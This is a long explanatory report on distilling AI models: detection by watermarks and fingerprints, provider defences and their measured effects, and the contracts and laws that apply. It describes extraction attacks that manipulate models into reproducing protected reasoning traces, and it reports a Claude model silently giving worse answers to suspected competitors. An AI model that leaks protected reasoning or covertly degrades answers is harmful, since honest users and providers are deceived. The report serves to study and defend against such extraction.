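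The researchers compared the two methods on students from a different model family than the stand-in, using only the students' outputs. At a threshold that produced no false alarms in 100 students trained on unmarked text, they detected 55% of students trained on fingerprinted text and 24% of those trained on text with the ordinary watermark. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

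The fingerprint also made the teacher worse. In this comparison, the teacher solved 67% of a set of school-level maths problems, compared with about 80% when the fingerprint was weaker. Few providers would accept that loss for all their customers. Xu and colleagues suggest fingerprinting only the answers to suspicious requests, but the trace then fades as the student's developer mixes in more unmarked text.

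Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, wrote in July 2026 that companies detect distillation mainly from requests, network addresses and similar records rather than from the behaviour of finished models.

### What a positive result proves

If a provider keeps its key secret and counts correctly, a very low p-value is strong evidence that the student's training data contained the provider's watermarked text. But the provider normally runs the test itself. For an outsider to confirm the result, such as for a court, the provider must share the key or let someone it trusts repeat the test.

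The result does not show who collected the text. DeepSeek says the web pages in V3's pretraining data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and SenseTime allegedly bought exchanges from data vendors. A provider could narrow down the source by using a separate key for a group of suspicious accounts. If the student then produced that key's green tokens unusually often, its training data must have included text sold to those accounts, although the buyer could have resold or published it. The test also cannot show whether anyone broke the provider's terms, which depends on the agreement and how the developer obtained the text.

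A negative result is even less informative, because a watermark can fade and some uses of a teacher put none of its text in the student's training data. If Claude only grades a student's attempts, the student learns from its own writing, which has no watermark. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude this way.

A student model can carry a strong trace of its teacher without gaining much ability. Sander and colleagues trained one student entirely on watermarked answers, and testing it for the watermark gave a p-value of about 10⁻³². Its average score on four tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and programming was 15.7, the same as before training.

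## How providers detect and block extraction

A watermark helps a provider only after someone has trained a student model on its outputs. Providers would rather stop people from collecting the outputs, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each described new defences and published figures on how well they work. The earliest defences apply when a customer opens an account, and the latest apply just before the answer leaves the server. Providers can't tell from any of them what the customer will do with the answer, so all of them also affect some people who are not distilling.

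### Identity checks

A provider can check who a customer is before accepting requests. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes people had most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. Stricter checks are hardest on the students and new founders these programmes are meant to serve, because they have little paperwork to show.

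An identity check can at best establish who opened an account, not who will use it or why. Even an employee of a genuine company can collect training data. Providers also sell their models through cloud platforms, which may know more about the customer than the provider does. When Anthropic bans one account in a reseller's network, another replaces it. Identity checks therefore mostly make each new account slower and more expensive to get.

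### Links between accounts

Once requests arrive, the provider can compare accounts. Anthropic looks for shared payment methods, similar wording and coordinated timing. According to Semafor, OpenAI uses machine learning and human reviewers to find users who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data.

All of this behaviour can be innocent. A company testing its own customer-service chatbot may use a stronger model to score thousands of conversations. OpenAI offers distillation as a service within its API, as *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani et al., 2025) points out, so some customers generate training data with its permission. If 300 students on one university network paste the same assignment into Claude an hour before the deadline, their traffic can resemble a coordinated campaign.

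A single account may reveal very little about an extraction campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning that began in the first week of July 2026. The volume was low until 24 and 25 July, when it rose sharply. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, or about four each. OpenAI stopped the campaign by 28 July. It says people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the campaign, but it isn't sure that all the operators belonged to the same group. It also says the requests did not necessarily succeed.

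OpenAI has acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week in 2026, and Asianet Newsable reports that the pace rose significantly over the summer. Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes within two hours of a campaign's start. At the peak rate Anthropic reported for Alibaba, nearly 3 million exchanges a day, a campaign could still complete about 250,000 exchanges in two hours. These counts don't show how many of the accounts belonged to distillers.

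Each provider sees only the traffic on its own service, so providers exchange technical indicators, such as details of suspicious infrastructure. OpenAI sent its findings from July to other developers and the government. Sharing helps them recognise a distiller who moves from one provider to another, but one mistake could also lead several providers to wrongly flag an honest customer.

### Classifiers and the base-rate problem

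Providers also run classifiers, which are models trained to tell extraction requests from ordinary ones. Anthropic's newest classifier screens for direct and indirect attempts to make Claude reveal its full reasoning. *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, an article on the French technology site KultureGeek, says the classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1. Anthropic had internal and external testers attack it, then fixed the gaps they found. Anthropic says the classifier wrongly flags less than 0.1% of legitimate requests.

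The classifier works in two stages. Typically in such a design, a fast model checks every request and passes the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate model. Suppose, hypothetically, that the fast model passes on 98% of extraction requests and 2% of legitimate ones, and the slow model then flags 97% of the extraction requests and 5% of the legitimate ones it receives. Together, the two catch 95% of extraction requests and wrongly flag 0.1% of legitimate ones. The slow model checks only about one request in fifty, so a provider could use a more accurate model than would be practical to run on every request.

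Even a classifier this good produces many false alarms, because extraction is rare. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests and 10,000 of them are extraction.

| | Extraction | Honest | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,500 | 9,990 | 19,490 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 9,980,010 | 9,980,510 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **9,990,000** | **10,000,000** |

Slightly more than half of the alarms are false. The chance that a flagged request really is extraction is

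$$P(\text{extraction}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{0.95\times0.001}{0.95\times0.001+0.001\times0.999}\approx 0.49$$

If 0.1% of all requests are extraction, and a classifier catches 95% of them but also flags 0.1% of legitimate requests, about half of its alarms are false. A false-positive rate below 0.1% therefore doesn't mean that fewer than one alarm in a thousand is false. Checking roughly 19,500 alarms by hand, at two minutes each, would take about 650 hours, and the reviewer would often be looking at a prompt that is harmless in itself.

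Evidence from many accounts helps because the provider can use it to find accounts where extraction is more common. Suppose shared payments and timing first lead the provider to a group of accounts in which one request in ten is extraction. In every 10,000 requests from that group, the same classifier would flag 950 extraction requests and 9 legitimate ones, so 99% of its flags would be correct.

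The July campaign used 4,000 accounts, and this classifier would flag nearly all of them at least once. Among a million honest accounts that send four requests each, it would also flag about 4,000, so only about half of the flagged accounts would belong to the campaign. If the provider can link the campaign's accounts, it can count their alarms together. It would expect 16 alarms from 16,000 honest requests and 15,200 from 16,000 extraction requests, so it could easily tell the two apart.

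This reasoning assumes that false alarms are independent, but they often aren't. A laboratory that studies how models reason may trigger the classifier every day with the same legitimate work, so ten alarms on its account are hardly better evidence than one. The provider needs a different kind of evidence, such as a payment method that the account shares with hundreds of supposedly unrelated customers.

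A classifier built to catch attempts to extract reasoning misses distillers who ask ordinary questions and keep the answers, because a single request may contain nothing for it to detect.

Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has also charged for some requests that it blocks before Claude answers, if it estimates that the filter's error rate is below 0.1%. This makes repeated probing expensive. Most honest customers would pay a trivial amount. A company that sends a million requests a month, of 10,000 input tokens each, might have 1,000 wrongly blocked, which would cost $40 at the Opus 5.5 input price if Anthropic charges only for the input. The blocks themselves matter more, since one can stop an agent halfway through a long task. A customer whose normal work resembles extraction could also have far more than 0.1% of its requests blocked.

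The defences cost Anthropic money as well. It says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At Opus 5.5 prices, each trillion would be worth $4 million if it were all input and $20 million if it were all output.

### Keeping hidden reasoning hidden

Both companies give most attention to reasoning traces, which they consider especially valuable as training data. OpenAI sends each trace to the customer's software in encrypted form, which the customer can't read, and the software returns it with the next request. This lets the model continue from its earlier reasoning without OpenAI storing it.

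OpenAI says the operators in July manipulated its models into reproducing protected reasoning, without breaking this encryption or getting into a database. Independent researchers found related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google early that month and reported them. According to Tom's Hardware, the researchers could not repeat the attacks after the providers acknowledged their report.

The new protections restrict where an encrypted trace will work. OpenAI ties each trace from GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to the conversation that produced it. If someone changes an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that came after it. *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that older models with weaker safeguards cannot read traces from these two models. Anthropic also stops older Claude models from reading newer models' traces, and a Sonnet 5.5 trace works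 only for the organisation whose request produced it. API accounts opened since 31 August cannot change certain earlier parts of a conversation with Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

OpenAI also trains its models to refuse requests for their reasoning, in case an attempt gets past the API's rules. A classifier then checks what the model writes, including the commands it sends to outside software, before the customer receives it.

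These rules can break legitimate software. Some developers' programs shorten old messages to save tokens. If the API then discards the reasoning, the model may have to repeat work at the customer's expense. Anthropic acknowledges that some integrations needed changes.

O'Shei, a software developer, objects to hiding reasoning traces. He argues that customers pay for those tokens, and that the reasoning often shows the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. Customers who cannot read it may not notice until the agent has done something destructive. Summaries of the reasoning partly meet this objection, but they can omit the step where the agent went wrong, so customers have to rely on the provider's monitoring to catch such errors.

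Protecting the trace does not protect final answers, grades or tasks. In OpenAI's own experiment, a student model trained on visible material did better than one trained on exact traces when both had little compute.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI measured

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that the new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The measurement covers only reasoning tokens. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the company as saying that the number of "reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" is now 10 to 100 times lower. That number would also fall if distillers gave up on reasoning and collected final answers instead.

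Anthropic also measures only what it can recognise as extraction on its own platform. Its figure would fall whether the new defences made some distillers give up, move to another provider, or behave in ways Anthropic doesn't recognise. Anthropic admits that it has not yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt against the new system.

Even a cut of 90 to 99% can leave a distiller with useful data. Anthropic reported nearly 3 million exchanges a day at Alibaba's peak. If each had yielded one trace, between 30,000 and 300,000 traces a day would remain after the cut. The s1 project used 1,000, and DeepSeek fine-tuned its distilled models on about 800,000 examples. A distiller would need between 3 and 27 days to collect as many as DeepSeek used, assuming its accounts survived that long.

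OpenAI reported its results on 20 November. It had six models attack its systems and adapt to the responses they got, rather than counting what real distillers took.

| What the attack tried to recover | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% succeeded | 0.2% succeeded |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% succeeded | 0.9% succeeded |

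The first result is a reduction by a factor of 270. An adaptive test is more demanding than replaying a fixed list of old attacks, because a defence can do well on such a list just by recognising the attacks. But OpenAI chose the attackers and ran the test, and people with months to work may find weaknesses that six models did not. The model changed along with its safeguards, so the figures do not show which of the new measures caused the improvement. OKDIARIO reports that OpenAI is also applying some of the measures to GPT-6 Astra, which could help separate their effects.

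A low success rate still matters if attempts are cheap. Suppose each attempt costs one cent and the test's success rates apply to each attempt separately. A trace from an earlier request would then cost about 2 cents at a success rate of 54% and $5 at 0.2%, so the total for 800,000 traces would rise from about $15,000 to $4 million. If failed attempts were free, the price per trace would hardly rise, but at the 0.2% rate the distiller would need 400 million attempts and would have to make them without losing its accounts. A low success rate therefore helps the provider much more if it charges for blocked requests and closes accounts quickly.

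Neither company has shown that its safeguards made any student model weaker. OpenAI's experiment with student models did not test the safeguards. A provider could test this by having two teams with the same budget collect outputs, one under the old safeguards and one under the new, and then training identical students on each set. A 99% fall in traces might leave the second student much weaker, or it might make little difference because the visible answers were good enough.

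### Changing the answer itself

The last place a provider can intervene is the text the customer receives. The provider can reword it, add mistakes or leave part of it out. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested all three methods in March 2026 and found that most versions barely affected the model trained on the text.

Jiang collected answers to 10,000 prompts from Qwen3-14B: 3,000 on mathematics, 3,000 on programming and 4,000 on other tasks. He applied each of nine defences to the same answers and trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the student, on each result. He then divided the student's score on each of three tests by that of a student trained on the unaltered answers, so a value near 1 means the defence had little effect. All but one of the 27 values lay between 0.930 and 1.026.

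Even the loosest paraphrasing did not help. The student trained on the paraphrases solved 69.4% of the maths problems, and the student trained on the originals solved 67.8%. Replacing 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones lowered the student's conversation score from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10 but hardly affected its maths. This student did slightly better at programming than the one trained on correct answers.

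The exception was removing the working and returning only the final answer, which cut the student's maths score to 31.4%. Its programming score was unaffected, since a program contains most of its own reasoning. But removing the working also cut the teacher's maths accuracy from 78.4% to 12.6%, so customers lost proportionally more than the distiller did. The drop in the teacher's accuracy is puzzling, because the teacher had solved the problem before the software removed anything. Some correct answers may have been removed along with the working, or left in a form the scoring program couldn't read.

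The teacher in this experiment also had its separate reasoning mode switched off, so the working that Jiang removed was the explanation a customer normally reads. OpenAI and Anthropic hide the reasoning trace but still return an answer with an explanation. Customers lose much less this way, but it probably also gives less protection against extraction.

Jiang's distiller was naive, since it asked each question once and trained on whatever answer it got. He reasons that a defence which fails against such a distiller would also fail against a more careful one. This reasoning is sensible, but other features of the experiment may have made the defences look weaker than they are. The teacher and student came from the same model family. The paraphraser was another copy of the model that became the student, so its rewording may have made the text easier for the student to learn. And because Jiang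 compared each student with a distilled one rather than with the untrained model, a value near 1 could also mean that the student had learned little from the teacher.

### Writing text that teaches badly

A more ambitious idea is to produce answers that are useful to read but harmful to train on. Savani and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2025. As the teacher model generates each token, their method favours tokens to which the teacher already assigns high probability and that would make a student model worse. Xu, Robey and colleagues adapted this method for fingerprinting.

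Here too, a small model serves as a stand-in for the unknown student. Let $p(t)$ be the teacher's probability for token $t$, and $q_\theta(t)$ the probability from the stand-in, whose parameters are $\theta$. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the stand-in's loss on the tasks the provider wants to protect, such as maths problems. The teacher then draws its next token from

$$p'(t)\propto p(t)\,e^{\lambda\Delta_t},\qquad \Delta_t=\nabla\ell(\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log q_\theta(t)$$

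Fine-tuning on token $t$ moves the stand-in's parameters in the direction $\nabla_\theta\log q_\theta(t)$, which raises the probability of $t$. The gradient $\nabla\ell(\theta)$ points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If the two directions align, $\Delta_t$ is positive, and training on $t$ makes the stand-in worse at the protected tasks. $\lambda$ sets the weight on this harm.

Computing the second gradient separately for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. Instead, the provider moves the stand-in's parameters a tiny distance $\epsilon$ along $\nabla\ell(\theta)$, which gives a slightly damaged copy, and compares the two models:

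$$\Delta_t\approx\frac{\log q_{\theta+\epsilon\nabla\ell}(t)-\log q_\theta(t)}{\epsilon}$$

A token counts as harmful to learn if the damaged copy assigns it a higher probability than the undamaged copy does. The example "The vehicle outside is a" uses invented harm scores to show how this affects the teacher.

| Next token | Teacher's probability | Harm score $\Delta_t$ | Probability with $\lambda=1$ | Probability with $\lambda=3$ |
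|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 0.70 | −0.5 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| van | 0.29 | +1.0 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| tram | 0.01 | +1.5 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

With the weaker setting, the teacher mostly writes "van", which is still a reasonable word. With the stronger one, it writes "tram" 13% of the time, although it originally gave that word a very low probability. A stronger setting harms the student more but also makes the teacher write strange or wrong text more often.

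Experiments show the same trade-off. *Answer-then-Edit* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The method reduced a 3-billion-parameter student's performance by 37.88%, but it also lowered the teacher's accuracy by more than 19%. A teacher that normally solved 90 problems out of 100 would then solve about 71 if that figure means percentage points, or about 73 if it means a share of the original score. The teacher's traces also contained odd tokens and grammatical errors. Another method, DOGe, which retrains the teacher's last layer, left the teacher's reasoning intact but weakened the student by only 4.38%.

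In July 2026, Li and colleagues instead proposed letting the teacher solve the problem normally and then editing its working. A small model first reduces the working to a list of abstract steps and the links between them. Software then merges neighbouring steps, and the teacher turns the result back into prose, leaving out the intermediate calculations and writing in a dense, formal style. The final answer is copied unchanged, so the teacher's accuracy cannot fall.

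Suppose a shop has three boxes of 12 pens, finds five broken and sells the rest for $2 each. The original working goes from 36 pens to 31 and then to $62. An edited version might read, "Revenue follows from applying the unit price to the saleable portion of the packaged stock, which yields $62." The answer is right, but the reader can no longer see the multiplication or subtraction.

Li and colleagues report that their method weakened student models more than either of the earlier methods while keeping the text natural. They tested it only on small models, with a teacher of 7 billion parameters and students of between 1 and 3 billion. The method draws on research that found dense and indirect explanations harder for human students to follow. This is a drawback in a product that people use to learn, because a child who asks for help with homework or an engineer checking a calculation needs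 the steps that the editing removes. The provider also has to wait for the complete working before editing it, which delays the answer and adds the cost of writing it twice.

### Altering answers for suspected distillers only

A provider can spare most customers these losses by altering only the answers it sends to suspected distillers. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend making such alterations subtle in their September 2026 advisory. An open refusal would reveal to distillers that they had been noticed, whereas slightly worse data could waste months of their work.

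Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, silently gave worse answers to people suspected of building competing models, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*. Its safeguards for cybersecurity and biology were visible and notified users when they passed a risky request to the older Opus 4.8. After protests, Anthropic promised to make the safeguard against competitors visible too and to send the requests it flagged to Opus 4.8.

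In an apology that Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic explained why it had hidden the safeguard. It said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust takes time, and that it could aim a hidden one more narrowly, with very few false positives. Anthropic now called the decision to hide it "the wrong tradeoff". It expects more false positives while it tunes the visible version, and WinBuzzer (2026) adds that adversaries can learn from the notices where the classifier intervenes.

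The harm to a wrongly suspected customer depends on how the provider alters its responses. Paraphrasing them would do little harm, but it gave no protection in Jiang's experiment. Wrong answers are much more harmful. If the provider corrupts 30% of its responses to a suspected account, an honest customer who sends 1,000 requests gets about 300 bad answers, with no sign that they are wrong. A programmer might build one into a product, or a researcher comparing models might publish a score that is too low. Both would assume that the model had made a mistake and have no reason to complain, so the provider might never learn that it had suspected the wrong customer. Yet the same rate of corruption barely changed how well Jiang's student model did at mathematics and programming.

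The base rate makes this worse, because if the provider acted on every alarm in the example with 10 million requests, more than half of the altered answers would go to honest customers. It could alter answers only for groups of accounts with much stronger evidence against them, but those groups can still include honest users, because resellers mix distillers' requests with other people's. With evidence that strong, the provider could instead close the accounts. An honest customer whose account was closed would at least know something had gone wrong, and could appeal or buy from someone else.

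## Contracts, law and state measures

When a provider closes an account, the distiller keeps the answers it has already collected. To get compensation or stop the distiller from using those answers, the provider needs help from a court or a government. No court is known to have decided a provider's claim that another developer distilled its model. Lawyers therefore argue from cases about scraped websites, copied databases and misused passwords.

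### What the terms forbid

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all forbid customers from using their services to build competing models. The companies revise their terms often, and the table uses versions from 2025.

| Provider | What customers may not do | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (business terms) | Use outputs to develop models that compete with its products | Models for classifying or organising data that the customer keeps to itself; fine-tuning through OpenAI's own service |
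| Anthropic (commercial terms) | Use the service to build a competing product or train a competing model, resell access, or help others do so | Anthropic's approval |
| Google (Gemini API terms) | Use the service to develop competing models, or try to extract or copy the model behind it | – |
| xAI | Use the service or its outputs to develop competing models | – |

What counts as competing is often unclear. ChatGPT answers legal questions in Malay, so a company that trains a Malay-language legal assistant on its answers may be competing with OpenAI, even if the company thinks OpenAI ignores that market. Anthropic's separate usage policy mostly avoids the problem by forbidding customers to train any AI model on Claude's outputs without authorisation.

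OpenAI and Anthropic also transfer to the customer whatever rights they have in the outputs, and Google says it will not claim ownership. The customer therefore owns the outputs, if anyone does, but has agreed to limits on their use. This weakens several claims a provider might bring.

Licences for open-weight models are usually looser. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and stated that users may distil it. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers many Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss, does not restrict outputs. Meta's Llama 2 licence forbade using the model's outputs to improve other large language models. Since Llama 3.1, Meta has allowed this, but a developer who distributes the resulting model must begin its name with "Llama". Google's terms for Gemma 3 treat a model trained on Gemma's synthetic outputs as a derivative, so Google's restrictions on using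 Gemma also apply to that model.

### Whom the terms bind

A contract normally binds only those who agreed to it. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a US appeals court enforced the licence on a telephone-directory database against a man who had bought the discs, but said the licence would not have bound a stranger who found a disc in the street.

Suppose a reseller opens 500 Claude accounts and sells its customers' conversations to a data vendor. A developer buys them, trains a model on them and publishes the weights. The reseller has broken its contract with Anthropic, but the vendor, the developer and the people who download the model never had one. The same is true of a researcher who trains on ChatGPT conversations that other people have posted online.

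A provider could still sue a second-hand recipient for interfering with a contract. In California, it would have to show that the recipient knew about the contract, deliberately acted to bring about the breach, and caused a loss. A developer that pays a reseller to collect reasoning traces from Claude fits this description well, since Anthropic's ban on resale is public. The claim would be much harder to prove against a developer that buys a finished dataset from a vendor without asking where it came from, because the breach had already happened by the time of the purchase.

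### Breach of contract

The provider's most straightforward claim against a customer who accepted the terms is breach of contract. A customer who used a false name is still bound by the agreement, though the provider must find out whom to sue. If the customer is an employee, the provider must also show that the employee acted for the company.

Proving a loss is harder. At 2,000 output tokens per exchange and $25 per million tokens, MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges would have earned Anthropic about $650,000. To recover more than a small sum, Anthropic would have to show that it lost business to a MiniMax model and that the model won this business because of Claude's outputs. Nobody has published a measurement that would establish that the outputs were the cause. A court could also order the customer to stop, but a provider can already close accounts without a court order.

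US copyright law may also defeat the claim. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed contract claims that X, formerly Twitter, brought against Bright Data, a company that scrapes websites. X's terms forbade scraping, but its users owned their posts, and the judge held that X could not use a contract to create its own copyright system for material it did not own. A distiller could make the same argument about answers that the provider has signed over to its customers. The provider could cite *ProCD*, where the court upheld a contract covering telephone listings that copyright did not protect. American courts disagree about how broadly that reasoning applies, so a provider's chances depend partly on where it sues.

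### Copyright

Copyright appeals to providers because it binds everyone, including people who never accepted any terms. But in the United States only human authors can create copyrighted works. A federal appeals court confirmed this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), where the applicant had named a machine as the sole author of an image. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, rules out copyright for this reason, and adds that a distiller does not obtain the parts of a model that copyright might protect, such as its software code. He also rules out patents, because distillation does not by itself copy a patented method.

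Some countries protect machine-made text by copyright, but the provider still has difficulty claiming that copyright. British law gives copyright in a computer-generated work to whoever made the arrangements for creating it, which could mean the customer who wrote the prompt. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court protected an image that a man had made with an AI model, and it treated the man, not the model's developer, as the author. A distiller who writes the prompts could therefore own the outputs. Even if the provider did hold the copyright, it might have transferred its rights to the customer in its terms of service.

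The closest American ruling on training a competitor concerns human writing rather than AI output. Ross Intelligence wanted to build a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, whose owner, Thomson Reuters, had refused it a licence. To train it, Ross bought about 25,000 question-and-answer memos from a contractor. The contractor had prepared them using Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. In February 2025 a federal judge found that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its copying was not fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. Thomson Reuters also accused Ross of inducing the contractor to break its Westlaw contract.

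Thomson Reuters v. Ross resembles second-hand distillation in almost every respect except copyright, on which the ruling depended. Thomson Reuters had a copyright to enforce because Westlaw's editors wrote the headnotes, whereas OpenAI's models write their own answers. Ross appealed, and the ruling concerns a search tool, not a model that writes text.

### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not have it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Sokhansanj thinks a trade-secret claim against distillers would very likely fail under current US law, because anyone with an account can obtain ordinary outputs. He discusses the strongest precedent for the providers, *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court let a trade-secret claim over the mass scraping of insurance quotes proceed. Each quote was public, but the defendants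 had allegedly taken enough to reproduce much of a private database. Sokhansanj distinguishes the case because distillers do not copy a database or any code. A model also usually generates each answer only when someone asks for it, so there is no stored collection to take.

Sokhansanj accepts that hidden reasoning would be different, but he wrote in July 2026 that there was no evidence of distillers obtaining it. Since then, OpenAI has described a campaign to recover protected reasoning, and Anthropic has reported that distillers extracted reasoning tokens from Claude. Both companies hide these traces from customers, and OpenAI encrypts them, which is good evidence that they took reasonable steps to keep them secret. A claim over exact traces is therefore considerably stronger than Sokhansanj's general conclusion suggests. It would still fail if the distiller had only prompted the model to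 write a plausible explanation afterwards, since that text was never secret.

Trade-secret law can apply to developers that never agreed to a provider's terms. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act covers anyone who acquires a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that it was obtained by improper means, which include misrepresentation. A developer could therefore be liable for buying hidden traces from a reseller that used false identities to get them. The Act can also apply to conduct abroad if part of the misappropriation took place in the United States, as it might if the provider's servers were there.

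Sokhansanj describes a recent lawsuit that accused a competitor of taking trade secrets by jailbreaking a model. Observers thought the claim highly questionable, and the parties settled before the court considered the merits. He also warns that labeling distillation as trade-secret theft in order to punish foreign companies could later affect ordinary disputes between American companies.

### Computer misuse

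The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. Breaking a website's terms generally does not violate the act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in return for money had not violated it, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was forbidden. By the same reasoning, a paying customer who asks Claude permitted questions does not violate the act by training on the answers.

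A claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is much stronger once the provider has shut the customer out. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court found that a company accessed Facebook's computers without authorisation when it kept collecting data after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its network addresses. Sokhansanj also cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who entered other people's credentials on a public state website to get protected records. He considers the Act the most promising legal route against mass distillation.

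Alibaba allegedly moved to another group of accounts when Anthropic banned the first, which is close to what Power Ventures did. The comparison is weaker for developers who only rent access from a reseller, unless they know that the provider has excluded them. Anthropic's public refusal to sell to Chinese companies may help show that they knew. In a civil case, the provider must also show at least $5,000 in losses, usually costs such as investigating an intrusion and repairing systems. Anthropic could probably meet that threshold, but the act would not compensate it for sales lost to a better competitor.

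### The objection that providers did the same

It looks inconsistent for providers to demand strict control over what others learn from their models. They built those models partly from books, articles and code whose authors had not given permission. Sokhansanj points out that providers have also benefited from open-source software and published research. Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally distil each other's models.

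Providers reply that reading public text is different from obtaining answers by deception. In June 2025 a federal judge held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books Anthropic had bought was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Providers can argue that such training creates something very different from the books, whereas a distiller breaks an agreement, often under a false name, to build a direct substitute for their product.

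This legal distinction is reasonable, but the providers do not always respect it themselves. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that Anthropic's software collected users' posts in breach of Reddit's terms and kept doing so after Anthropic said it had stopped. Anthropic disputes the claims. If they are true, Anthropic did to Reddit much of what it accuses Chinese developers of doing to Claude. The fair-use argument also makes copyright even less useful to providers, since a company that defends training on novels can hardly object on copyright grounds to training on its chatbot's answers.

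The objection would probably not protect a distiller in court. American judges can refuse some remedies to a claimant who has behaved badly, but usually only if the misconduct is closely connected to the dispute. How Anthropic acquired books has little to do with whether someone used false accounts to query Claude. The objection is more persuasive as an argument against giving providers new rights over outputs, which is how Sokhansanj uses it.

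### What makes a jurisdiction permissive in practice

A provider that wins in a US court still has to collect on the judgment. The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's court judgments, so a Chinese court decides each request under Chinese law. Chinese courts have enforced some American commercial judgments since 2017. Guidance that China's Supreme People's Court issued at the end of 2021 made enforcement easier, but it doesn't cover judgments on intellectual property or unfair competition. A judgment for breach of contract would therefore have a better chance of being enforced than one for trade-secret theft. An arbitration award would have a better chance than either, because both countries belong to the New York Convention, a treaty under which courts enforce foreign awards.

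How well a jurisdiction protects a developer also depends heavily on where the developer keeps its money and customers. Alibaba has shares listed in New York and sells cloud services internationally, so a US judgment could hurt it even if no Chinese court enforced it. A start-up with all its assets in Beijing would have much less to lose.

Some countries have also made it easier to train models on copyrighted material. Since 2019 Japan has allowed anyone, including companies, to copy works for data analysis, provided that the purpose is not to enjoy their content and the copying does not unreasonably harm the owner. Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 has a similar exception. Unusually, section 187 also voids any contract term that excludes or restricts the permitted use. A distiller in Singapore might therefore hope that OpenAI's ban on training competing models has no effect there.

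Singapore's copyright law probably does not override a provider's contractual ban on training on its model's outputs. Section 244 permits people to copy works, and recordings of performances, for computational data analysis, which includes training a program on examples. Section 187 protects that permitted use from contractual restrictions. But under Singapore law an author has to be human. If a model wrote an answer with little human contribution, the answer is probably not a copyright work, so copying it needs no exception. Section 187 then has no permitted use to protect, and the provider's ban stands.

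An answer could contain protected material, such as a passage from a novel or a customer's own essay that the model has edited. The exception might apply to those parts, and the ban might be void for them. The distiller would still need lawful access to the material, and the act gives bypassing a paywall as an example of unlawful access. A distiller that had opened accounts under false identities would struggle to show that its access was lawful. It would also have to persuade a court that a ban on building a competing product restricts data analysis, at least indirectly, and that Singapore's rule overrides a contract under California law. Courts have not tested these points, but the exception seems to help, at most, an honest customer with an unusual dataset.

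Exceptions of this kind therefore matter much more for pretraining on human writing than for distillation, where they remove a copyright claim that providers could hardly bring anyway.

### China's unfair-competition law

On paper, China's law fits the alleged campaigns at least as well as American law does. A revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law took effect on 15 October 2025. Article 13 forbids businesses to obtain or use another business's lawfully held data through fraud, coercion or evasion of technical controls, if doing so harms that business and disrupts fair competition. Creating false accounts and evading bans resemble the prohibited fraud and evasion. Because the article covers use as well as collection, a provider might also have a claim against a developer that trained on the data.

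A Chinese developer can win protection for a model under unfair-competition law, without relying on copyright. In a case that became widely known in 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled on that basis against an app maker for using the structure and parameters of a ByteDance model that turns camera images into cartoons. The app maker's conduct was much closer to copying the model itself than distillation is.

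An American provider would also have to show that answers written on request are data it "holds", even though it delivered them to a customer who owns them under the contract. If Anthropic sued, the defendant could also argue that the company has no business in China to harm, because it refuses to sell there. Anthropic could reply that Chinese models compete with Claude in other countries.

No American provider is known to have tested the law in a Chinese court. Suing is unattractive because the provider would have to give evidence about its detection methods to the court and to its competitor, and because the Chinese government has already taken a side in the dispute. China is therefore permissive mainly because nobody has enforced the relevant rules on behalf of foreign providers, and less because it lacks such rules.

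### American measures from April to November 2026

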